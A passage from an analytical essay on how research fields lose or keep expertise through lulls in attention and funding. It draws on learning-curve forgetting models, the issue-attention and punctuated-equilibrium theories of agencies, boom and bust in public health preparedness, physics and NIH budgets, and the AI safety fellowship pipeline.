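Here t is the month, and K(t) is the organisation's stock of usable know-how at the start of that month, counted in units of past output. The number of units it makes during the month is q(t). λ (lambda) is the monthly retention rate, the share of know-how that is still usable a month later without practice. The exponent b measures how strongly know-how reduces cost. If b is 0.32, doubling K cuts the cost of each unit by about 20 percent. If λ is 1, nothing is forgotten and K is the total number of units the organisation has made.

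Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, applied this idea to American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. They estimated λ at about 0.75 a month, which would leave only 3 percent of a yard's know-how after a year without production. Lanier Benkard (2000) studied the labour that Lockheed used to build its L-1011 TriStar airliner. Lockheed's output fell sharply in the mid-1970s, and its later aircraft took more labour than the learning curve predicted. Benkard estimated λ at about 0.96, which would leave 61 percent after a year.

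The ship result has not held up well. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used the original records in the National Archives, allowed for changes in what the yards were building, and found a much smaller rate of forgetting, which "may well be zero". *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) showed that estimates of learning in the same yards changed after accounting for investment in equipment, and that some of the apparent gain in productivity came from sacrificing quality. Production data for three American armoured vehicles also give little support to rapid forgetting.

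Suppose that an organisation stops work completely for 24 months. With λ at 0.96, its remaining know-how is 0.96²⁴, or about 38 percent of what it had. With b at 0.32, its first unit after the break costs 0.38^(−0.32) times as much as before, which is about 37 percent more. The answer depends heavily on which estimate of λ is right:

| Monthly λ | Know-how left after 24 idle months | Unit cost on restarting |
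|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (Argote and colleagues) | 0.1% | About 9 times as high |
| 0.96 (Benkard) | 38% | 37% higher |
| 1.00 (the low end for Thompson) | 100% | No change |

A ninefold increase is hard to believe, and 0.75 probably exaggerates forgetting, but zero forgetting is also hard to believe if everyone has left. The shipyards and Lockheed were still producing when economists measured them, so applying the model to a complete stop goes beyond its data. λ also combines several processes, since an organisation can lose know-how when its workers forget, when they leave, or when the product changes.

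Research also cannot be counted in identical units. For AI safety, the model can therefore help in thinking about a funding gap, but its numbers are not a forecast.

### Keeping a team or rebuilding one

The two costs can be compared using the same model. Suppose a team has worked at a steady pace for years, so that each month's new experience just replaces what it forgets. It stops for 24 months, then resumes at its old pace. With λ at 0.96 and b at 0.32, the 37 percent penalty takes about 22 months after the restart to fall below 10 percent. The extra costs total between six and seven months of the team's normal budget. Paying everyone to do nothing during the gap would cost 24 months' budget and, in the model, would not reduce those extra costs, because only work maintains know-how.

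Continuing some of the work is better value. If the team continued at a quarter of its old pace, it would have 53 percent of its know-how after two years, and the penalty on returning to full pace would be 22 percent. The reduced work would cost between six and seven months' budget, produce six months' worth of results, and save about two months' budget later. On these assumptions, continuing makes sense even if the results are worth only about three-quarters of what they would normally cost.

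This arithmetic favours rebuilding because it leaves out the cost of recruiting people, replacing equipment and finding lost records. It also assumes that somebody suitable wants the job. The weapons programme gives an idea of how much these things matter. Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, told a House committee that the agency made the first B61-13 bomb in May 2025, almost a year early. Hoagland had explained that NNSA could use production lines already making other B61 bombs. It had no such line for Fogbank, and that work ran a year late.

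Shipbuilders make a similar argument about gaps between orders. In *An Enterprise Model of Rising Ship Costs* (2007), Coleman, Summerville and colleagues linked rising costs to learning lost between ships and to an unstable workforce. They worked for Northrop Grumman, which owned naval shipyards at the time and would have benefited from steadier orders.

The national totals can't settle the comparison, because both include weapons and buildings the country would have had to pay for even if nobody had forgotten anything. Williams asked for $27.4 billion for weapons work and said NNSA would no longer be "solely" a scientific stewardship organisation, because it now had to concentrate on production. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an October 2026 audit of staff cuts, describes a $200 billion effort lasting two decades.

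Cost is the right basis for the decision only when a delay does little harm. Rebuilding is too slow if the field will need the skill before it can hire people, train them and let them make their early mistakes. A funder can estimate how long rebuilding will take, but should probably add a margin, given how badly the physicists at Livermore misjudged their progress. Extra money shortens some steps, such as buying equipment, but does much less for a newcomer who needs several years working with an experienced colleague. After a complete break, there may be no such colleague.

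AI safety could face this problem even after a short gap. If evaluators need two years to become good at finding dangerous behaviour, a team that restarts when a worrying model appears will miss that model and probably several of its successors, unless AI systems can supply the missing skill. Some of what the old team knew would have gone out of date, which reduces the loss. But people who had kept working through the gap would know the current models and could start training newcomers immediately.

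## The view that a surge of attention leaves lasting institutions

Someone has to employ AI safety experts while attention is low. Governments sometimes do, because they set up agencies and programmes while the public is worried and keep them running after the public has moved on. The American economist Anthony Downs argued that institutions outlast public concern in this way, in an article usually cited for its claim that interest in most problems soon fades.

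### The issue-attention cycle

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) examined why Americans had become much more worried about the environment within a few years, although the environment had changed far more slowly. Downs concluded that public alarm follows its own five-stage cycle, in which the stages vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad situation exists and alarms some experts, but the public hardly notices. A dramatic event, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, can then set off the second stage, which Downs called alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. People are frightened but confident that the country can solve the problem quickly, partly because they expect politicians to promise a solution.

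The third stage begins as people learn how much money a solution would take and what people would have to give up. Many problems come from arrangements that benefit millions of people. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but drivers like having them. In the fourth stage, interest gradually declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others get bored. By then another issue has usually entered its own second stage and has the advantage of being new. The fifth stage, the post-problem stage, is a long period of low attention with occasional revivals.

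Downs expected only some issues to go through the cycle. These tend to harm a minority, usually less than 15 percent of the population, so most people have no personal reason to keep thinking about them. They also come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting, or no longer are. Public interest in the causes of the riots, for example, fell sharply when television had no more riots to show.

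In a less familiar part of the article, Downs wrote that the institutions, programmes and policies governments create at the peak "almost always persist" after public interest fades, and often have some effect. An old issue can also regain public interest periodically or become attached to a newer one. For these reasons, it will almost always get more attention and effort, on average, than an issue the public has never discovered. If he was right, a field gets less attention and effort after a surge than at its peak, but more than it got before.

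The institution Downs used as his example did not last, though one of its programmes did. The Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for President Johnson's War on Poverty, still existed in 1972, although poverty had faded as an issue and the office's programmes had much less money than they needed. Congress replaced the office with a new agency in 1975 and abolished that agency in 1981. Head Start, a preschool programme that the office had launched in 1965, outlasted both.

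### Counting changes in government

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on the whole US federal government. They used its official manual to code every change in its organisations from 4 March 1933, the day Franklin Roosevelt became president, to 1 July 1982. They classified each of the 2,071 changes as an initiation (a completely new organisation), a succession (one or more new organisations replacing an old one that did similar work) or a termination (abolition without a replacement).

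Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, but the decades differed. Public works, agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, during Roosevelt's New Deal. Defence, international affairs and housing peaked in the 1940s, welfare and transportation in the 1960s, and energy, health and justice in the 1970s. The environment, the issue that interested Downs, was the most concentrated, with 22 of its 33 events in the 1970s and none before the 1960s.

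Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Of the twelve policy areas that came up in the answers, seven had public concern and government reorganisation peak in the same decade, and four had reorganisation peak one decade later. Welfare was the only area where reorganisation peaked first. This suggests that public concern often leads governments to build institutions, although data grouped by decade can't show the order of events precisely.

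Their evidence for a lasting effect comes from five areas: defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation. Activity in these areas was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Areas that peaked in the 1930s had no earlier period for comparison, and those that peaked in the 1970s had no later one.

That figure is weaker than it looks. The "1930s" in the data last less than seven years, while the "1970s" run until the middle of 1982, which makes the later periods seem busier. Education's total activity actually peaked in the 1970s, so it had no later period either. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, is missing from the five. Converting the counts to yearly rates, and swapping education for housing, gives a more mixed result:

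| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity rose in three areas and fell in two. The biggest rise was in defence, where the Cold War gave the government work to do regardless of public interest. Activity is also an odd measure of effort, because abolishing an agency counts as much as creating one. Peters and Hogwood partly answered this objection by noting that new organisations also tended to be more common after a peak in attention than before it.

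Their data on replacement are stronger. Of the 2,071 events, 786 were initiations and 973 were successions, leaving 312 terminations. So when the government closed an organisation, it replaced it about three times out of four. In commerce, successions rose from 38 percent of all events in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s, as officials reorganised what the New Deal had built. One reason is that a government that creates many organisations quickly makes mistakes and has to correct them. In other cases the original need ended, a better policy required a different kind of body, or politicians' priorities changed.

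The environment was the only named policy area where abolition was more common than replacement, with 11 terminations and 7 successions. These numbers are small, but they come from the issue Downs used to illustrate his cycle.

### How long agencies last

Counting changes does not show how many agencies survive. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 251 of 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 were gone by 1997, which is about 59 percent, though Lewis gives the figure as 62. An earlier and much-cited study by Herbert Kaufman counted only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, but it left out any agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it missed most of the short-lived ones.

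Political turnover was one of the main causes of termination. Opponents who fail to stop an agency's creation try again when they gain power. After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, they eliminated the Bureau of Mines, which had existed since the early twentieth century, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. They also ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Lewis counted such transfers as terminations if the agency lost its name, its place in the government and its original function, so the 59 percent figure overstates how often expertise was lost.

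Organisations created during a surge provide a closer test of Downs's claim. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traces the 63 federal bodies that Roosevelt's government set up between 1933 and 1936, during the Depression. Fifty-four percent lasted no more than 12 years. Sixteen still existed in 2007, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Social Security Administration. A body that survived its first 20 years had a good chance of lasting much longer.

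Democrats held both the presidency and Congress when 83 percent of the closures happened, so opponents did not cause most of them. Some of the bodies had probably finished their work. The 25 bodies that Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average, compared with 23 years for the rest. The eight that began with an executive or departmental order averaged less than nine. These are simple averages, and the short-lived emergency relief bodies may explain part of the gap. The comparison is still relevant to the British and American AI safety institutes because both began without a law establishing them.

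A surge of attention leaves some institutions that last for generations, but the typical New Deal organisation was gone in about a decade, so it is too strong to say that such institutions "almost always persist".

### Agencies that outlive their experts

A research field needs more than surviving institutions, because an agency can keep its name, budget and legal powers while its skilled staff leave. In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved two of its research agencies from Washington, D.C., to Kansas City, Missouri. Both survived, but GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) found that the size and productivity of their workforces fell for a time. GAO also reported that staffing took about two years to recover, and that by then recent hires made up a larger share of the workforce than before. Federal News Network's *USDA has recovered from attrition, but new research staff is less diverse*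 described lost experience as the remaining problem.

These two agencies would hardly register in a count like Peters and Hogwood's. The National Biological Service would count as a loss, even though most of its biologists kept working for the government. Organisation counts can mislead in either direction, and nobody has produced a comparable count of experts.

### What the cycle leaves out

Nisbet and Huge collected the usual criticisms of Downs in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (2006). Many researchers complain that he did not explain what drives the cycle, and that he neglected how people define an issue and how competing issues affect it. The complaint about competition is a little unfair, since he did say that newer issues push out older ones, but he said little about which issue wins. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk partly filled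 this gap in 1988 by arguing that newspapers, legislatures and similar bodies can each deal with only a limited number of problems, so campaigners have to compete for room.

A case from Nisbet and Huge shows that attention to an issue can peak and leave almost nothing behind if the peak is low compared with the rest of the news. In 2000 an environmental campaigner had taco shells tested and found StarLink, a genetically modified maize that the US government had approved only for animals. Food companies recalled millions of boxes, and press coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record. But the story broke during a very close presidential election, and the dispute over the Florida vote soon crowded it out. Public concern barely moved, and regulation changed only slightly.

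Peters and Hogwood also pointed out that Downs did not make clear whether people realise the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. What a surge leaves behind depends heavily on the order. If the government has already created an agency, the agency's employees will defend it to keep their jobs, and its clients will defend it to keep their benefits. If people realise the cost first, there may be no agency to defend. Peters and Hogwood added that wars and energy crises do not fade just because people tire of them, so issues driven by outside events need not follow the cycle.

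### Long stability and sudden change

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a rival account, punctuated equilibrium, in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes very fast. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) attributes this pattern to limited attention. A government can deal with thousands of issues at once if it leaves each to a small community of specialists, but the president and Congress can deal with only a few at a time. Most policies therefore stay with the specialists, who make small adjustments and resist outside pressure. When an issue does reach the president and Congress, newcomers arrive, and each one's involvement encourages others to join.

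Crime policy in the United States is one of their examples. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings on crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. After that, the three stopped moving together and specialists took over crime policy again, but in institutions that the surge had changed.

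The two accounts agree up to this point but differ on what happens later. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones write that institutions created during a burst of attention "do not disappear when public concern dies away" and may be the burst's most important legacy. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for their main book, described such arrangements that last for decades and added, "Then they die."

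Nuclear power was their main example. In the mid-1950s Americans expected it to produce electricity "too cheap to meter", and a small group of officials and companies controlled policy with little interference. Twenty years later the public thought it was dangerous. Opponents took their case to other parts of government, whose involvement made the industry look worse, and this attracted more critics. The small group lost its control over policy, which had once seemed secure.

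Baumgartner and Jones also argued that institutions become vulnerable because most social problems have many sides, while a new institution usually gets authority over only one or two. A programme that gives poor children a hot lunch may do so very well and still look like a failure when politicians become more concerned about crime in poor neighbourhoods. Those politicians may then reform it or set up a rival programme.

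The theory is better at explaining past changes than at predicting new ones. Baumgartner and Jones admitted that researchers poorly understand how a neglected side of an issue suddenly becomes important, so nobody can say in advance which institution will change next. Both accounts were also based on American politics. Neither fits the attention that Canada's government and public gave to nuclear energy and acid rain between 1977 and 1992, although a critic has disputed the data and statistics behind that result.

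### What happens to the experts

On Downs's account, experts who find jobs in new agencies during a surge can expect many of those jobs to continue, though with too little funding for the work. The field shrinks gradually but stays larger than it was before the surge. When public interest revives, experienced people are still available to train newcomers. The main risk is slow decline, as underfunded agencies fail to replace staff who retire.

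According to punctuated equilibrium theory, a community of specialists can protect its institution for years, perhaps decades, while few outsiders are watching. When politicians or the public come to see the problem differently, the same experts can lose their position very quickly. A new surge of attention is therefore not always good for people already in a field, because the newcomers may want different experts.

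An institution's purpose also affects which skills it preserves. If a government creates an institute to test whether AI models can help with cyberattacks, people who can run those tests will have jobs through a lean period. Researchers who study why a model deceives its users may not, even if both groups were equally prominent during the surge.

The records of real agencies suggest a less orderly future than either account. Many experts would go through mergers, transfers and changes of leadership during a lean period, and each of these gives experienced people another reason to leave. The danger would be greatest after an election and in the first decade or so of an agency's life. Funding can also disappear soon after every surge, as it has repeatedly in pandemic preparedness, which is hard to reconcile with Downs's optimism.

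Attention to AI safety was probably still near a peak in late 2026, but the government institutes working on it had already started to change. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under Lewis's definition, a new name alone is not a termination. But both governments dropped the word "safety", and Baumgartner and Jones's work suggests this could matter, because officials can change how they describe a problem before they change whom they employ to work on it.

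## The view that boom and bust does the damage

Downs expected institutions to outlive a surge, but their ability to hire and keep people still depends on how steadily their money arrives. Many people who work on pandemic preparedness think unsteady money is the main problem. They argue that a field that gets a lot of money for a few years and then very little ends up with less expertise than one that gets a modest amount every year. Experts take years to train, and few will wait without a job for the next emergency.

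### Panic and neglect

The phrase most often used for this pattern, "panic and neglect", appears in the title of *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness. The group started work after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, with support from the World Bank and the Wellcome Trust, a British health charity. The group wrote that governments spend heavily in response to a serious outbreak, then neglect preparedness once news coverage fades. Its chair, Peter Sands, thought this would be hard to change because "the mark of success is that nothing happens", so preparedness loses out to goals that voters can see.

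The group wanted only small sums. In a country whose health system already worked reasonably well, better preparedness might cost less than a dollar per person a year. The group cared more about where the money came from. It wanted most countries to pay for preparedness from their own budgets, because aid can shrink when donors' priorities change. In poorer countries, donors would concentrate on one-off costs, such as laboratories and specialised training, and the countries would take over the running costs wherever they could. Spending temporary money on things that will remain after the funding ends is a sensible rule for any field with unreliable funders.

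The group asserted its diagnosis more than it tested it, and some later evidence points against it. *Follow the money*, a study of international health funding, found that donors disbursed more than $165 billion for preparedness and related work from 2016 to 2022, at a fairly consistent rate. That period began just after the Ebola epidemic and ended during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it may not have included much neglect. Still, aid did not show the collapse between the two that the phrase "panic and neglect" implies.

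### The American preparedness grants

The United States has the longest record. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, it set up the Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme. Through this programme, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives yearly grants to the health departments of every state, four large cities and counties, and eight territories and associated states. The grants pay for laboratories, disease surveillance, emergency planning and the salaries of people who do this work.

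No single source covers the whole series using one definition. *Public Health Preparedness*, CDC's state-by-state account, covers 2002 to 2007, and DomPrep, a trade publication, gives the figure for 2009. The 2014 figure is from CDC's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement (PHEP) Program*. Fact sheets by Trust for America's Health, a nonprofit that campaigns for higher public health spending, cover 2020, 2023 and 2026. The last column below adjusts for consumer price inflation, assumed to be 3 percent a year after 2024.

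| Fiscal year | Grants | In 2024 dollars | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $918 million | $1,600 million | After the anthrax letters |
| 2003 | $970 million | $1,650 million | Smallpox supplement |
| 2006 | $991 million | $1,540 million | Pandemic flu supplement |
| 2009 | $689 million | $1,010 million | Swine flu appears |
| 2014 | $612 million | $810 million | Ebola |
| 2020 | $675 million | $820 million | COVID-19 begins |
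| 2023 | $735 million | $760 million | COVID-19 emergency ends |
| 2026 | $735 million | About $690 million | After the cuts of 2025 |

Supplements masked the early decline in the grants. Congress added $100 million for smallpox in 2003 and between $100 million and $225 million a year for pandemic flu from 2005 to 2007. Without those supplements, the grants fell from $918 million in 2002 to about $722 million in 2007, a drop of nearly a third after inflation. A health department that looked only at its total would have seen little change until the supplements ended.

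By the time Ebola reached the United States in 2014, the grants were worth about half what they had been in 2002. COVID-19 brought several small increases, but inflation outpaced them, so the standing programme now has less money in real terms than when the pandemic began. The administration has asked for $350 million for fiscal year 2027, less than half the current amount, according to CDC's budget table. Trust for America's Health wants $1 billion.

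These grants have mostly declined slowly, with no single crash. The boom and bust happened in the emergency money that Congress added on top of them.

### Emergency money and how it ended

COVID-19 brought far more money than the preparedness grants ever had, but nearly all of it was temporary. Trust for America's Health (2024) gives three examples. CDC's programme for reading the genes of viruses and bacteria normally gets $40 million a year, but in 2021 it received over $1.7 billion, which was due to run out in 2024. A national system for finding viruses in sewage cost more than $500 million to build, and the administration then proposed $20 million a year to keep a much smaller version going. CDC also gave health departments $3 billion in one-off money to hire staff.

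When mpox spread in 2022, restrictions on COVID-19 funds made it hard for health departments to use them for mpox vaccination clinics, even where the two outbreaks overlapped. In 2023 Congress took back some of the unspent money, including about $430 million for tracking diseases.

A much more sudden cut came in March 2025, when the Department of Health and Human Services said it would end more than $12 billion in pandemic-era grants. *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) reports that about $8.9 billion of this was in a single programme for epidemiology and laboratories. Courts blocked the terminations for the states that sued and for the District of Columbia, but the cases were still unresolved at the end of the year. Katherine Wells, who runs the health department in Lubbock, Texas, complained mainly about the speed. She said in *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis*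 (McKillop, Lieberman and Farberman, 2025) that with six months' notice she could have found ways to continue some of the work.

Congress refused most of the further cuts that the president proposed for 2026, and CDC's budget stayed at roughly $9.1 billion, but the agency still lost staff. *The Cost of Cutting American Science* (Partnership for Public Service, 2026) found that CDC's workforce was 26.7 percent smaller in February 2026 than in September 2024. By May the decline was about 28 percent, or 3,600 people, according to *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (Trust for America's Health, 2026).

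This episode only partly fits the theory of panic and neglect. Emergency money was bound to end, and much of it had already ended by 2025. But CDC lost staff because a new administration decided to shrink the agency, and steady funding from Congress did not prevent the losses.

### What the emergency money could not buy

Laboratories can buy sequencing machines within months, but they have more trouble finding people who can tell an unusual result from a faulty one, or who know which hospital will answer the phone on a Sunday. Trust for America's Health argues that temporary money cannot sustain local expertise, relationships and trust, because people build these through shared emergencies, training and exercises. The group is arguing for a bigger budget, but its point matches Collins's finding that knowledge moved through personal contact in the laser laboratories.

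Spending emergency money well takes skill. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) explains that, as a condition of the preparedness grants, health departments must plan how they would hire staff, sign contracts and distribute federal funds in a crisis. They must also run exercises and record what went wrong. A department that laid off the people who did this work would be slower to use the next surge of money.

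A recent outbreak shows what a permanent team can do. California's health department runs a small programme that treats infant botulism, a rare illness. Its staff noticed that cases were rising and that some of the babies had drunk the same brand of formula, and they alerted CDC. As McKillop and colleagues recount, laboratories began testing the formula and the manufacturer recalled it. By March 2026 the outbreak had hospitalised 48 babies in 17 states, all of whom were treated successfully. The programme had to exist before the outbreak because its staff were the ones who detected it.

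### Who left

Surveys suggest that many public health workers want to leave, though the share depends on the question. The main survey of state and local staff ran from September 2021 to January 2022 and had about 45,000 respondents. Hare Bork, Robins and colleagues (2022) reported in *Workplace Perceptions and Experiences Related to COVID-19 Response Efforts* that 72 percent had worked on the pandemic, 44 percent were considering leaving within five years, and about 27 percent were considering leaving within one year.

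Many public health workers who were thinking of leaving their jobs did not plan to leave the field. *Public health workforce survey data (2016–2021) related to employee turnover* reports that about 7 percent of all staff expected to take another government job in public health and 4 percent expected to take one outside government. Together, these two groups made up more than a third of those who named a destination.

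Actual departures are better evidence than intentions. A study in Health Affairs compared agencies' staff lists from 2017 and 2021 and found that 46 percent of the workers had left, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That is about 14 percent a year, which is lower than the turnover at a typical American employer. Worryingly, though, departures were concentrated among younger and newer staff, who would have replaced today's experts.

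Losing a leader does more damage in a small office. *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic* documents that 51 local health officials in Kansas left their positions between March 2020 and August 2021. They came from 41 of the state's 105 counties, and 29 of those counties were rural or even more sparsely populated.

The pressure continued after the pandemic. The de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, helped run a 2024 survey that nearly 57,000 people answered. The foundation's 2025 brief on epidemiologists reported that a high proportion planned to leave their jobs, or the field altogether, and attributed this to burnout and a lack of chances for promotion as well as recent upheavals. Its *PH WINS Pulse Check* (2026) followed up with 13,486 of the survey's respondents in March 2026. Only 4,827 (36 percent) replied, and many of them planned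 to leave their organisations. The follow-up probably missed many people who had already left, so it may understate the loss.

### What lasted

Some of what the post-2001 surge built still worked many years later. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* reports that by 2017 nearly every American health department could mobilise staff for an emergency and distribute vaccines and drugs, which had not been true before the attacks. Laboratories also kept some of their gains. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes a brief surge in spending during which many of them hired staff, bought equipment and began identifying microbes by their genes. New national laboratory networks followed in 2004 and 2005. When COVID-19 arrived, health departments used their preparedness grants to support laboratories, surveillance and salaries.

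The number of workers also held up better than the campaigners' figures suggest. *Aggregated 50-State, Regional, and State-Level Trends* shows that state and local governments had 635 health employees per million Americans in 2000 and 618 in 2023. The total number of these employees was about 192,000 in both 2008 and 2016, although local health departments are often said to have lost more than 51,000 jobs between 2008 and 2017. The most likely explanation is that the 51,000 figure counts every job lost and does not subtract those later refilled.

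A workforce can lose experience while its headcount stays stable, though, if newcomers keep replacing people who knew the work. Nobody knows how much experience has been lost. The federal government has listed 15 abilities that a health department needs in an emergency, but GAO found that the government does not collect information on which departments have them.

A more basic problem with blaming boom and bust is that funding can be too low as well as unsteady, and in public health it was both. McKillop and colleagues report that state and local departments were short of about 80,000 full-time staff before COVID-19. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes CDC's core budget as relatively flat from 2011 to 2021, before adjusting for inflation. That is roughly the steady, modest funding that critics of boom and bust recommend, and it left the country badly prepared. *Reexamining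 Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* says that one-off emergency money produces a short spike in resilience, after which many of the gains are steadily lost. This is probably right, but keeping some of the gains is better than never having had them. The case against surges is stronger where the money goes mainly into training people, because training creates expectations that a later cut will disappoint.

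### How the training lag creates a surplus

Suppose a field has 100 trained people, all of them employed. A surge begins, and everyone expects the number of jobs to keep growing. Universities start admitting 60 students a year to a three-year course. Just as the first students are about to finish, funding falls and only 120 jobs are left.

The universities can stop admitting students that day, but three cohorts are already in training. Once they finish, the field has 100 + (3 × 60) = 280 trained people for 120 posts, so 160 have no post. The field still has 20 percent more posts than before the surge, yet more than half of its trained people cannot find work in it. If it had trained seven people a year instead, it would have had 121 people for the same 120 posts.

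The actual surplus would be smaller than this arithmetic suggests, because some people retire or change careers. Employers also benefit from being able to choose the best 120 people from a much larger group. But their choice affects which expertise the field retains. If they keep all 100 experienced people, they have posts for only 20 of the 180 newcomers, and most of the field's training is wasted. If they favour newcomers because they are cheaper to employ, the field loses experienced people who could teach them.

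The next students see this and choose other fields. If demand then recovers, the field is short of people for at least as long as it takes to train new ones. Economists call this a cobweb cycle because its graph spirals like a web. They first used the idea to explain gluts and shortages of farm produce.

### Physics and biomedicine

American physics went through both boom and bust. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American politicians and scientists warned that the Soviets were training two or three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. The historian David Kaiser has shown that these warnings left out the qualifications in the study behind the claim. Federal money poured into physics departments, and the number of physics doctorates rose from about 500 a year in the mid-1950s to about 1,500 in 1970. Kaiser compares the boom to a speculative bubble, in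 which hype attracts investment and the investment seems to justify the hype.

The American physics boom ended while students were in training. In the late 1960s the Vietnam War strained the federal budget, the military became less willing to pay for basic research, and most graduate students lost their exemption from the draft. Someone who had started a doctorate in 1965, when jobs were easy to find, typically finished around 1971. That year, according to Kaiser's *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011), more than a thousand physicists competed for 53 jobs through the profession's main placement service. The number of new doctorates then fell by nearly half over the decade. The number rose again with the defence spending of the 1980s, and many of those graduates faced another poor job market after the Cold War ended.

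The boom also changed what students learned. Kaiser compared quantum mechanics courses and textbooks and found that lecturers with very large classes concentrated on calculation, which is easy to teach and mark. They cut back on open discussion of what the theory means, and some of that discussion returned when classes shrank in the 1970s. A surge can therefore leave experienced people with too many students to pass on their judgement well, even while money is plentiful.

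The bust had one benefit. A group of underemployed physicists in Berkeley spent the 1970s on questions about quantum theory that most of the profession considered a waste of time. One of their mistaken proposals, for sending signals faster than light, led other physicists to prove that nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. That result is now basic to quantum cryptography. The case shows that people without a post can still contribute, though relying on this would be a poor way to plan a field.

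Biomedical research went through a milder boom and bust. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. It then stopped the increases, and by 2013 inflation had cut the budget's purchasing power by roughly a fifth. Universities had meanwhile built laboratories and hired researchers, all of whom needed grants. The success rate for NIH research grant applications fell from about 30 percent during the doubling to about 20 percent by 2006. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen found in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown had caused substantial problems, particularly for younger researchers.

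NIH's budget had only stopped growing. Even after inflation, it was still far larger than before the doubling. But a biomedical doctorate takes about six years, often followed by several more in temporary research jobs, and each professor trains many more people than are needed to replace that professor. A system like this must keep growing to employ its own graduates. Some of the trouble began before the doubling, and the doubling made it worse.

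### Fellowships in AI safety

AI safety is now training people much faster than it has created jobs in the past. Newcomers usually enter through a research fellowship, where they spend a few weeks to several months on a project supervised by an experienced researcher. A forecast made in the spring was that these programmes would graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, but it is uncertain because it relies on one person's unpublished survey of the programmes. It also counts graduations, and some people complete two or three fellowships before they find a job. It probably mixes intensive full-time programmes with part-time remote ones too. If a quarter of the graduations are repeats, the number of different people is between 1,500 and 1,900, which is still more than the whole field employed in 2025.

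There is no good public count of job openings, but they can be roughly estimated from the field's past growth. The field grew by about 40 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, and another year at that rate would add about 440 jobs to the existing 1,100. If a tenth of the existing staff also left and were replaced, there would be about 550 openings, or roughly one for every three graduates. If the field instead started with 2,000 people, the top of the plausible range for late 2026, the same calculation would give 1,000 openings. That is still too few for the graduates, and some of those jobs need someone much more senior than a recent fellow.

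Employers' experience is consistent with this view. Organisations report receiving hundreds of applications for a single job, 670 in one case. Yet some positions stay empty for months because employers have few senior staff to supervise newcomers and so look for people who can work alone. They also say that progress in AI is shifting demand further towards experienced people. The field therefore has a surplus of newcomers and a shortage of experts even before any fall in funding.

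What happens to fellows later is less clear. MATS, one of the most prestigious fellowships, reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10 percent founded organisations in the field. A comparison of several other programmes also suggests a figure around 80 percent, but its author gives several reasons to distrust it. The rate almost certainly does not apply to everyone graduating in 2026. Employing 80 percent of 1,500 to 1,900 graduates would take 1,200 to 1,500 jobs, so the field would have to more than double from its 2025 size in a single year. Some graduates will return to university or live on short grants, and a programme may reasonably count them as working on AI safety, but this is weak evidence that they will still be doing so in three years.

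AI safety can adjust faster than physics because its basic training is short. A fellowship can shrink its next cohort within months when jobs start disappearing. In the example above, if the course took three months instead of three years, only about 15 people would be partway through it when funding fell. The others would have finished earlier and had some chance to work. Many fellows can also program and train AI models, which makes them employable elsewhere.

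After the short course, a fellow who starts work in 2026 may still need several years beside experienced colleagues before supervising anyone. If posts disappear in 2028, the field would still have plenty of applicants and could run new fellowships almost at once, but it would lack the people who had been due to teach the new fellows.

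## The dispute over spending now or saving for a lean period

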